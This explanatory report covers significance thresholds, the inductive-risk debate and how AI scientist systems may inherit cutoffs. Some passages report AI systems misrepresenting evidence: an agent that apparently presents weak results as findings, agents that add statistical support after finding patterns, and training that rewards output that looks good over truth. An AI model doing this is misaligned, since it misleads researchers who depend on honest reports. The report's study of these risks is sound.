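# Statistical significance thresholds across fields and how AI scientists use them

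## What a significance threshold is and how a model could inherit one

A statistical significance threshold is a cutoff for claiming that an effect is real. Researchers calculate how likely they would be to get data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect, and they claim a finding only if that probability is below the threshold. Much of psychology and biology uses a threshold of one in twenty, while particle physicists usually claim a "discovery" only when the probability is about one in 3.5 million or lower.

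Systems built on language models now run analyses and draw conclusions too, sometimes without anyone telling them how much evidence to require. They learned from a literature that routinely applies these cutoffs. They might apply the cutoffs unchanged, adjust them to the field or the stakes, or follow no consistent rule. A small invented trial can introduce the statistical terms needed to tell these possibilities apart.

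### A trial with 100 patients

Suppose researchers give a new blood-pressure drug to 50 patients and a placebo to 50 others. Blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/50) = 2 mmHg, which is how much it would typically vary by chance from one such trial to the next. Average pressure in the drug group turns out to be 4.4 mmHg lower than in the placebo group.

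The researchers start from the null hypothesis, here the assumption that the drug does nothing. Their result is 4.4 / 2 = 2.2 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, about 2.8% of such trials would show a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, is therefore 0.028. Physicists prefer to report the distance itself and would call this a 2.2 sigma result, where sigma is the number of standard deviations between a result and the no-effect value. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, converts five sigma to a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. This p-value is one-sided, meaning it counts only deviations in the direction of the expected signal.

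The significance threshold, or alpha, is the p-value below which researchers declare a result significant. People often confuse alpha with the p-value itself. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that researchers are supposed to fix alpha in advance as part of the study's design, whereas the p-value is unknown until the data come in. If a drug trial gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, the result is significant with alpha at 0.05 but not with alpha at 0.01.

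A false positive is declaring an effect that doesn't exist, and alpha is the rate at which this happens if the drug does nothing. A false negative is missing an effect that does exist. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when it exists, so the false-negative rate is one minus the power. Suppose the drug really lowers pressure by 6 mmHg, which is three standard errors. Results would then scatter around 6, and the power is Φ(3 − z), where z is the cutoff in standard errors (1.96 for a two-sided alpha of 0.05) and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The power is therefore Φ(1.04), or 85%.

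With the number of patients held at 100, a stricter cutoff has the following effect.

| Cutoff | Smallest difference that passes | False positives if the drug does nothing | Power if the drug lowers pressure by 6 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.9 mmHg | 1 in 20 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 5.2 mmHg | 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 0.001 | 6.6 mmHg | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| Five sigma (one-sided) | 10 mmHg | about 1 in 3.5 million | 2% |

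As the threshold tightens to five sigma, the result needed for significance rises from 3.9 to 10 mmHg, but a working drug's results still scatter around 6, so more of them fall short. At five sigma, this trial would almost never detect a drug that works. To keep 85% power, the researchers would need about 400 patients. When the sample is fixed, as it is for anyone analysing an existing dataset, lowering one error rate raises the other, so choosing alpha requires a judgement about which error is worse.

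Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, such as sleep, cholesterol and mood, and the drug affects none of them. The chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. The blood-pressure result of 0.028 would no longer pass, and the power to detect a true drop of 6 mmHg would be 49%.

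The arithmetic is easy, but it is often hard to know how many tests to count. Physicists who look for a peak anywhere in a range of energies must correct for all the places where one could have appeared (the look-elsewhere effect), and the Particle Data Group concedes that the relevant search region is somewhat ambiguous. Researchers can also have this problem without running 20 formal tests. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* introduced a statement of principles that the American Statistical Association (ASA) approved in 2016. According to that statement, anyone who chooses what to present based on the results, without telling the reader, has compromised the p-values.

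### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the drug is useless, so a p-value of 0.028 does not mean there is a 2.8% chance that it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs really lower pressure by 6 mmHg, the rest do nothing, and each drug is tested in its own trial of 100 patients. At alpha 0.05, about 85 of the working drugs pass, and so do about 45 of the 900 useless ones. Roughly a third of the "significant" drugs are therefore false positives, even though each useless drug had only a 5% chance of passing. If half the candidates had worked, the share would have been about one in eighteen. The proportion of false positives depends on how many of the candidates work, which the p-value does not measure.

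A p-value does not measure the size of an effect either. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both observe a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Someone who sorts results by whether they fall below 0.05 would report a conflict between the trials, even though both observed the same difference.

A large p-value also does not show that there is no effect. If the blood-pressure trial had found a drop of 3.6 mmHg, the p-value would have been 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that the data do not contradict at the 0.05 level) would have run from −0.3 to 7.5 mmHg. That interval includes the 6 mmHg that the researchers hoped for. Greenland and colleagues also calculate that when two studies test a real effect with 80% power each, one will be significant at the 0.05 level and the other will not about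 one time in three. So a verdict rule (the rule that turns a set of estimates into "supported" or "not supported") can give the wrong verdict even when every p-value is correct, for instance if it counts significant studies.

### Where an AI scientist has to decide that evidence is enough

An AI scientist is a system built on a language model that chooses analyses, runs them and draws conclusions with little human direction. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code for experiments, plots the results, writes a paper and then reviews it. Such a system has to judge evidence when it drops an idea, picks the version of an experiment to build on, stops running analyses or calls a hypothesis supported, and when a reviewing model passes the paper. Only the judgment that a hypothesis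 is supported resembles a significance test, but the earlier choices determine which p-values the system has when it makes that judgment.

Designers also differ on what the final check should be. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) contrasts The AI Scientist, which relies on simulated review, with its own system, which tests every claim statistically on data held back from the search.

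Outsiders often cannot reconstruct these decisions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 autonomous research systems, 83% had publicly released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without a trace, readers cannot tell how many tests a system ran before reporting a p-value.

### Three routes by which a threshold could reach a model

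During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and it can acquire a rule that nobody has stated. If papers usually follow "p = 0.03" with a claim and "p = 0.07" with "no significant difference", a model that predicts the continuation well has learned a cutoff along with the phrasing. People pass on the 0.05 threshold in a similar way. In a 2014 post that helped prompt the ASA statement, the statistician George Cobb observed that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that scientists use it because their colleges taught it.

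The literature also contains thresholds other than 0.05, such as five sigma in physics papers. It contains misreadings too. The studies collected in the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* show that readers make fewer mistakes with confidence intervals than with significance tests, but that many still overstate what an interval guarantees. Corrections appear as well, including a list of 25 misinterpretations that Greenland and colleagues compiled. Pretraining could therefore leave a model with one universal cutoff, a different cutoff for each field, or a good understanding of why cutoffs mislead, which it may or may not apply when analyzing data.

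A model could also inherit a threshold from feedback and scoring in later training. Developers adjust a pretrained model by rewarding some of its answers over others, often according to human ratings. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that this pushes the model towards output that looks good to the evaluator, but not towards truth unless developers build verification into the training. If raters expect the model to report a result confidently at p = 0.04 and dismiss it at p = 0.06, the model will learn to do so.

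Automated reviewers also have cutoffs. Lu and colleagues built a reviewing model and compared its accept-or-reject decisions with those of a major machine learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 0.69, against 0.66 for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. The model accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, and rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the human reviewers. The two sets of papers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that reviewers with similar accuracy can make very different proportions of each type of error. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare versions of their system. A developer who used such scores as a training reward would be teaching the model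 being trained the reviewer's cutoff.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) gives a related warning that data-analysis agents can find a pattern first and add statistical support afterwards, treating a significant p-value like a passed software test.

A model can inherit a threshold most directly from its task instructions, including any code that checks its work. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI scientist on 36 datasets, among them gravitational-wave signals, chest X-rays and recordings of birds. The code around the model rejects a leading finding if all of its p-values are 0.05 or higher, unless the system's own verdict is that the result is null or insufficient. That cutoff is the same for all 36 datasets, although the layout of the finished paper varies by discipline (biomedical papers put their methods at the end, for example).

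In 26 of these 36 runs, the system tried to finish with a non-significant analysis still in the paper, and the code made it remove the analysis. Li and colleagues read this as the model presenting weak results as findings. But the check flags any non-significant analysis other than the leading one, so it could also have caught controls that the model meant to report honestly as null. The rule also fits poorly with the ASA statement's recommendation that researchers disclose every analysis they ran. Over the whole suite, the code moved 67 analyses out of the manuscripts and into the stored record. It still counts them when correcting for multiple testing, which limits the statistical damage, but someone who reads only the paper will not see them.

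### Four possible behaviours

However a model acquires its implicit threshold, that threshold is the strength of evidence it requires in practice when nobody has given it one. Four patterns are possible, and this report later compares the evidence about models with them.

A model might apply one cutoff everywhere, almost certainly 0.05. It might apply each field's own cutoff, so that the invented trial's 2.2 sigma result would be significant in psychology but not in particle physics. It might set a cutoff by weighing the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative, and require more evidence when the false positive would be worse. Or it might have no stable cutoff, with verdicts that vary with the wording of the question, the model or the run.

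An experimenter can separate these patterns by holding the numbers fixed and changing one thing at a time.

| Behaviour | Change the field | Change the costs of error | Change the wording, model or run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff everywhere | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same |
| The field's own cutoff | Verdict follows the field's convention | Verdict stays the same within a field | Verdict stays the same |
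| Cutoff from costs | Verdict changes only if the costs differ | Cutoff tightens or loosens with the costs | Verdict stays the same |
| No stable cutoff | Verdict may change, but not in line with conventions | Verdict may change, in no consistent direction | Verdict changes |

A model that applies a cutoff of 0.05 everywhere and a model that follows each field's convention will give the same answers in psychology, where the convention is 0.05. An experimenter can tell them apart only in a field with a different cutoff, such as particle physics. The test also has to involve analysing data, because a model can correctly state that physicists use five sigma and still call a 2.2 sigma bump a discovery in its own analysis.

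As the example of the 1,000 drugs showed, a significant result is more likely to be real when the hypothesis was plausible beforehand. A model can therefore reasonably change its verdict to account for plausibility or the quality of a study. A change counts as instability, the fourth pattern, only when the evidence, the background knowledge and the stakes all stay the same.

Instructions can hide a model's default thresholds. If a prompt contains "use alpha = 0.05", a model that complies will seem to have one universal cutoff, even if it would otherwise use different cutoffs in different fields.

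## Why choosing a threshold weighs one error against another

Someone who writes "use alpha = 0.05" into a prompt has decided how much evidence a model should require, usually without giving a reason for the number. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century what would justify such a choice. Some hold that the justification must include a moral judgement about the harm that errors cause, while others hold that scientists can do their work as scientists without making one.

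### The argument from inductive risk

The case for the moral view usually starts from Rudner's (1953) essay *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner first set aside three familiar arguments that he thought too weak: that people must value knowledge to have science at all, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that their personalities affect their work. Defenders of value-free science could accept all three. They said that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that a good scientist tries to keep personal bias out of it.

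Rudner looked for a value judgement inside the method itself, and argued as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

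We would want strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

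Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis logically requires a judgement about how serious a mistake would be. In statistics, he located this judgement in the choice of a significance level. He quoted a textbook's statement that the levels researchers commonly used, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, came from custom and not theory. He left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out whether scientists actually think about the seriousness of mistakes as they work.

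The philosopher Carl Hempel named this risk of error "inductive risk." His *Science and Human Values* (1960) explains why data alone cannot settle questions of value. Research can show that a large dose of morphine will end a dying patient's suffering, but not that ending the suffering matters more than prolonging the life. Even if a being could tell us every consequence of every choice, we would still have to decide which ones to prefer. If Rudner's third step is right, researchers can't find the correct threshold just by collecting more data.

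### Jeffrey's objection: report a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let each user decide how bad an error would be. Suppose that tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify a use, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it forces the vet and the doctor to share one standard. Picking the strictest standard that any user could need doesn't help, because it would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which bears on so many decisions that nobody could say how much harm wrongly accepting it would do.

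He admitted that this would be hard. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the debate in 2000 with the example of cancer tests on dioxins, objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities.

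Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, replies that in practice the series is short. He imagines a test in which 25 of 100 rats exposed to a chemical develop malignancies, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, so it is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.01. A researcher who follows Jeffrey would combine this result with a prior probability, and could then ask how reliable the prior and the statistical approximation are, and after that how often the pathologists misread a tissue sample. Henschen thinks the questions end about there. He is probably right about how researchers behave, but they stop by using a figure, such as the pathologists' error rate, without attaching a further probability to it, and Rudner could fairly call that accepting the figure.

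A more practical reply to Jeffrey is that scientists share responsibility for what people do with their conclusions. Henschen answers this objection with a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. If seismologists think it 95% probable that no major earthquake is coming, they should not tell residents they are safe. They should tell them to leave home if being caught there in an earthquake would be about 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. Schurz had in mind the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, after which an Italian court sentenced experts to prison for reassuring residents. A higher court later overturned most of the convictions.

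Reporting a probability lets the audience weigh the errors itself, but often the audience can't use one. Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to grade its confidence instead of issuing plain verdicts. Critics pointed out that its categories were too coarse to convey the uncertainty, and that the panel still had to decide which studies to count. It left out a study of the West Antarctic ice sheet, for example, because the study had not yet been peer reviewed. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics had good objections to Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. An AI scientist that reports a probability likewise lets its users weigh the errors, but it needs a cutoff if it has to return "supported"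 or "not supported".

### Levi's objection: believing is not acting

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but denied that moral consequences must determine when they do so. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) argued that a scientist can accept a hypothesis without having any action in mind. On his view, someone who seeks only the truth has no stake in which hypothesis turns out true and regards no error as worse than another.

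A significance test seems to break this rule, because researchers usually guard more carefully against false positives than against false negatives. Levi argued that when a result falls short of the threshold, researchers should suspend judgement rather than accept that there is no effect. Suspending judgement is not a mistake, even if the effect is real. On his view, alpha roughly measures how cautious researchers are in looking for the truth.

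Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, argued that a scientist could accept that Rudner's drug is not toxic, on evidence that only just warrants the belief, and still oppose its general use before further testing. Audi also argued that scientists can adopt a standard of acceptance in advance, on grounds that concern only knowledge, and then apply it without considering the practical stakes of each case. Rudner's argument doesn't rule out such a standard.

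One reply is that nobody seeks only the truth. Ohnesorge points out that there are endless true statements no scientist would bother to establish. Scientists want truths that explain and predict things, and these aims can conflict. *Bias and values in scientific research* (Wilholt, 2009) likewise starts from the position that outside influences can't be neatly separated from pure science.

A stronger reply, in my view of the exchange the decisive one, grants Levi his truth-seeker.

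Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, observes that anyone forming a belief balances wanting to believe true things against wanting to avoid believing false ones, and that the theory of knowledge doesn't determine how to weigh them. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall believed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, on evidence that did not convince his colleagues. He then drank a culture of the bacteria, became ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus suggests that Marshall, whose research funding was running out, had more to gain from being right than his colleagues did, and that both sides could have been reasoning responsibly.

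Henschen gives a narrower defense of Levi. If researchers announce a discovery that isn't real, others will waste years studying its mechanism or properties. This reason to guard against false positives involves no moral judgement, and he offers the Higgs boson as an example. But someone still has to weigh the wasted research against the loss from overlooking a real discovery, and that comparison doesn't produce a particular number such as 0.05.

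### What the two sides still disagree about

Many specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science. Douglas (2023) still argues in *The importance of values for science* that scientists need social and ethical values to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) accepts in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that values play this role, but thinks they raise the standards for objectivity instead of damaging it.

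Some philosophers still reject Rudner's argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that it shows only that scientists can be wrong, which everybody already accepts. They add that a significance threshold helps researchers decide whether a pattern in the data is real, but that nobody accepts a theory on that basis alone. To show that smoking causes cancer, for example, researchers had to rule out other explanations by several methods. They also expect disputes about social values to be harder to resolve than disputes about evidence, so they think bringing values in would make conclusions less justified.

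Their point about theories is sound, and it limits what any single p-value can decide. It is a weaker defence of a system that analyses one dataset and announces whether a hypothesis is supported, because there the threshold largely determines the conclusion. Both camps agree that, for a given dataset, a stricter threshold means more missed effects. They disagree about whether consequences outside science may determine the balance between false positives and missed effects, but this doesn't change how the trade-off is calculated.

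### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

Philosophers who thought that values should influence thresholds rarely said where to set them. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) answered this question with signal detection theory, which doctors and weather forecasters use to choose cutoffs for tests and warnings.

Jeffrey illustrated the idea with a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. The skater should go if falling in is as bad as skating is good, but should stay on the bank if falling in is five times as bad, even though the ice will probably hold.

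In a significance test for the blood-pressure trial from the previous section, let z be the observed difference divided by the standard error of 2 mmHg. If the drug does nothing, z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If it works, z varies around δ (delta), the true effect measured in standard errors. Suppose δ = 2.8, a drop of 5.6 mmHg. Researchers often plan for this value because it gives a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold 80% power.

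The researchers will claim an effect whenever z exceeds some cutoff c. Let π be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Then the probability of a false positive is (1 − π) × (1 − Φ(c)), and the probability of a false negative is π × Φ(c − δ), where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. Multiplying each by its cost gives

expected cost = (1 − π) × cost of a false positive × (1 − Φ(c)) + π × cost of a false negative × Φ(c − δ).

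Dividing everything by π × cost of a false negative doesn't change which cutoff is best, and leaves

K × (1 − Φ(c)) + Φ(c − δ).

Here K is the prior odds against the effect, (1 − π)/π, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false positive to the loss from a false negative.

Raising the cutoff slightly reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The expected cost is lowest where the saving and the loss are equal, which happens when a result exactly at the cutoff is K times as probable if the drug works as it is if the drug does nothing. For two bell curves this ratio, the likelihood ratio, is e^(δc − δ²/2). Setting it equal to K and taking logarithms gives

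c = δ/2 + ln(K)/δ.

When K = 1, the best cutoff is halfway between 0 and δ. It rises as K increases.

| K | Cutoff for z | One-sided alpha | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 4.8 | 1.96 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.013 | 0.72 |

The middle row is the usual convention, since a two-sided test at 0.05 allows 0.025 in each direction. So for a trial of this size, the conventional threshold is best if K is 4.8.

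This threshold's K of 4.8 means that a false positive is 4.8 times as bad as a false negative only if the drug is as likely to work as not. In the example of 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 worked, the prior odds were nine to one against. A K of 4.8 then means that a false positive is only about half as bad as a false negative (4.8/9 = 0.53). The same threshold fits opposite views about which error is worse because K combines how plausible the effect is with how bad each mistake is.

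Tuberculosis testing is a more extreme case. Kaivanto and Steel use a 1971 estimate, based on a physician's own valuations, that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. They assume a fairly weak test (δ = 1) and apply the same ratio in three places.

| Place | Share of people with the disease | K | Alpha with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 in 10,000 | 5.0 | about 0.02 |
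| Romania | 12 in 10,000 | 2.1 | about 0.10 |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 87 in 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The American threshold is strict even though a false alarm counts for very little, because the disease is so rare there that a loose threshold would produce very many false alarms. Rudner's essay leaves out this factor, the base rate. He described testing at the 5% level as being wrong one time in twenty over the long run, which is true only when there are no effects to find. Kaivanto and Steel say that later writers on inductive risk have also given base rates very little attention.

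The cost of an error should be measured as the extra cost compared with the correct verdict in the same situation. In an estimate for lead poisoning, a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case cost $4,361, so missing a case cost an extra $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct negative. With 12% of people affected, K is 0.43, and the best one-sided alpha for a test with δ = 2.8 would be about 0.14.

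A field that applies 0.05 to small and large studies alike is also, in effect, weighing the errors differently in each. Quadrupling the number of patients in the blood-pressure trial halves the standard error and doubles δ to 5.6. If K stays at 4.8, the best cutoff rises to 3.08, a one-sided alpha of about 0.001. Keeping the cutoff at 1.96 would make sense only if K were about 0.009, which at even prior odds means that missing the effect would be about 110 times as bad as a false positive.

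The researchers could also use the formula to follow Jeffrey's advice. The trial's result, z = 2.2, is about 9.4 times as probable if δ is 2.8 as it is if the drug does nothing. The researchers could report only this ratio. A reader whose K is 4.8 would then conclude that the drug works, while a reader whose K is 10 would not. A follower of Levi could use the formula too, by counting only the harm each error does to the search for knowledge.

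This model assumes that the effect is either zero or exactly δ, but real effects can take any size, and researchers seldom know the prior odds or the costs of the errors. Kaivanto and Steel also warn against inferring motives from a threshold. The values that would justify 0.05 may not be the reason anyone adopted it, since people also choose thresholds out of habit or convenience. The same warning applies when researchers infer error-cost ratios from language models' verdicts.

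### Following a threshold because others do

Nobody could work out K for every test, and Kaivanto and Steel think it would be unreasonable to expect researchers to. Most researchers use the threshold that others in their field use. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, argues that the fact that others use a threshold is itself a good reason to use it.

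He begins by asking whether we could simply pick the most reliable method. Suppose all 80 million people in Germany took a rapid HIV test, and 40,000 of them carried the virus. The test would find almost all the carriers and wrongly flag about 240,000 healthy people, so it would be right 99.70% of the time. A fake test that always came out negative would be right 99.95% of the time, and would be useless. Counting correct answers therefore can't tell us which method is best. That depends on which errors matter more, and also on how many definite results a method produces for a given effort. (Wilholt calls this last quantity "power", but it isn't the statistical power defined earlier.)

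Without a shared standard, researchers would balance the two kinds of error differently, and readers would have to investigate each team's values before using its results. A shared standard solves this problem. Several standards would work, as with rules about which side of the road to drive on, as long as everyone follows the same one. One of Wilholt's examples is treating 0.05 as the highest reasonable significance level.

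On this basis, he also defines a researcher as biased if they break their community's standard to make a result they prefer more likely. Someone who quietly relaxes alpha to 0.10 for a favourite hypothesis does wrong because readers will assume 0.05, even if 0.10 would have been a sensible convention.

On Wilholt's view, a student or a model can follow a threshold properly without knowing the reasons for it. Readers can rely on the result as long as the threshold is the one they expect. A model that replaced 0.05 with its own optimised threshold would mislead them unless it said so. But the model has to know which convention its readers will assume.

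Ohnesorge accepts that coordination is a reason to adopt a standard, but only a provisional one. He compares thresholds with early thermometers. Nineteenth-century physicists had to decide whether to define temperature by the expansion of mercury, air or alcohol, and at first had no evidence that any was best. Agreeing on one let them work together. They then tested the substances against each other, and evidence gradually replaced convention as the reason for the choice.

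His main example of a convention that needs correcting comes from drug trials. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of first-phase trial results unpublished. If they published everything, researchers would be better at detecting harms and no worse at detecting benefits. Wilholt's definition does not count withholding these results as bias because the practice is standard, even though publishing them would plainly be better.

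This example differs from choosing a significance threshold because publishing more data improves the evidence, while moving a threshold on the same data always trades one error for the other. Evidence still matters to the choice through K, because the share of tested hypotheses that are true is a matter of fact. A field that finds its hypotheses are true less often than it thought has a reason to tighten its threshold, even if its view of how serious each error is stays the same.

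Someone who follows a convention without knowing the reasons for it won't notice when those reasons no longer apply, so in Ohnesorge's view someone else has to keep checking whether they do. A model trained on published papers may need such checks more than a student does. Most of those papers will predate any recent change in the threshold, so the model could keep using the old one after the field has changed it.

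Magnus describes a student who has learned to call results with p-values below 0.05 significant but doesn't know that the number involves a trade-off. It would be odd to say that the threshold reflects the student's values. It may instead reflect the values of statisticians who understand it, or of earlier researchers and institutions who settled on it for reasons since forgotten. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for this persistence of old values in current practice.

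Some inertia is unavoidable, because a discipline that kept reopening every decision would never get anything done. But inertia can expose people to risks they would reject if someone spelled them out, so Magnus thinks institutions need ways to revisit old standards. He also allows that a trade-off may reflect nobody's values. For example, an engineer might cut corners to ship software on time, exposing its users to risks that no one weighed.

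A model that learned 0.05 from the literature is in much the same position as Magnus's student. But a model could also have picked up the number from its raters or its instructions, so its verdicts alone would not show whose values they reflect.

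## How research fields settled on different thresholds

Rudner's textbook attributed the common significance levels to custom, which was largely right for 0.05. Particle physicists and geneticists later adopted much stricter thresholds and explained why, while economists adopted a looser one with little explanation. Documents from these fields show how much each field considered the two ingredients of K, the plausibility of an effect and the seriousness of each error, and how much it was adjusting for the number of tests or following habit.

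### The origins of 0.05 and 80% power

Ronald Fisher, a statistician at an agricultural research station in England, did the most to spread the 0.05 threshold. His handbook for scientists, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), pointed out that chance alone moves a result more than 1.96 standard deviations from its expected value one time in 20. Since 1.96 is nearly 2, Fisher called it "convenient" to treat that point as the limit for significance. A researcher who used two standard deviations would follow up a false lead about once in 22 trials.

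The limit also fitted many researchers' habit of expressing uncertainty as a "probable error", which is about two-thirds of a standard error. Fisher noted that three probable errors come to about two standard errors. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*, the economist Francis Edgeworth described a stricter test in 1885, which required a difference of about 2.8 standard deviations. That is a two-sided p-value of about 0.005, the threshold reformers proposed more than 130 years later.

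*On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes Fisher in 1929 calling the one-in-twenty level "arbitrary, but convenient". It also quotes his stricter condition that scientists should regard a fact as established only if a properly designed experiment rarely fails to reach that level. A single p-value of 0.04 therefore doesn't establish a finding by Fisher's standard, which requires repeated experiments.

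The idea that researchers should choose alpha by weighing errors came from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, twenty years before Rudner's essay. They doubted that a test could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for rules that would keep researchers from being wrong too often in the long run. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared choosing a rule with an old problem about how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control each risk, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

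Fisher saw less of a trade-off. He wrote in his handbook that small effects would escape notice when data were too few, but that lowering the standard of significance would not solve the problem. Later researchers mixed the two approaches, taking the number 0.05 from Fisher and the vocabulary of errors from Neyman and Pearson. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003) describe modern testing as an anonymous hybrid, in which people treat Fisher's p-value, a measure of evidence in one experiment, as if it were Neyman and Pearson's alpha, a long-run error rate. Neyman and Pearson had asked researchers to weigh the two kinds of error against each other, but they seldom did so outside regulation, where agencies wrote special rules for drug trials and tumour tests.

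The psychologist Jacob Cohen tried to get researchers to consider false negatives again. In *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992), he proposed 80% power as a general convention. He thought that much lower power would make the risk of missing real effects too high, and that much higher power would require more participants than most researchers had the resources to recruit. At 80% power and an alpha of 0.05, the risk of a false negative is 20%, four times the 5% risk of a false positive.

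This ratio compares only error rates. The relative harms that a threshold implies also depend on the prior odds, as the cost formula in the previous section showed.

Psychologists did not follow Cohen's convention in practice. He had found that studies in the 1960 volume of one leading journal had an average power of 48% to detect a medium-sized effect, so the risk of missing such an effect was about ten times the risk of a false positive. When other researchers checked the successor journal's 1984 volume, they found that only 2 of 54 articles mentioned power and none had calculated it. They blamed the hybrid method, which gives a clear yes-or-no result at 0.05. Cohen suspected that psychologists paid too little attention to effect sizes and that new methods spread slowly. He also allowed for other thresholds, such as 0.01 per hypothesis when a study tests several and 0.10 for exploratory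 work, but wrote that researchers rarely depart from 0.05.

### Five sigma in particle physics

In the 1960s physicists found many short-lived particles by plotting the masses of the debris from collisions. A new particle showed up as a bump, an excess of events in a narrow range of masses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the five-sigma standard to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who was trying to explain why so many of the claimed particles had failed to reappear.

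Rosenfeld estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would create several four-sigma bumps and hundreds of three-sigma ones annually, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. He advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, and experimenters to treat anything less as a reason to repeat the experiment. His advice was very close to a Bonferroni correction for one year of the whole field's output, which divides 0.05 by 100,000 to give a one-sided p-value of 0.0000005, or 4.9 sigma.

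Physicists also chose which plots to present after seeing the data, which made false discoveries more likely. In his Nobel lecture, Luis Alvarez described a program that hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred computer-generated ones that contained no particle. The first physicist to try it judged two of the fakes significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Physicists have since given other reasons for five sigma. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, discusses systematic errors, such as a misjudged background, which extra data do not remove. If the true systematic uncertainty is twice their estimate, and it dominates the analysis, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. He also describes a "subconscious" use of prior probability, in which physicists want stronger evidence for a result that contradicts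 a well-tested theory. Grosso and colleagues add that a false discovery may lead other physicists to reorganise their research around a particle that doesn't exist.

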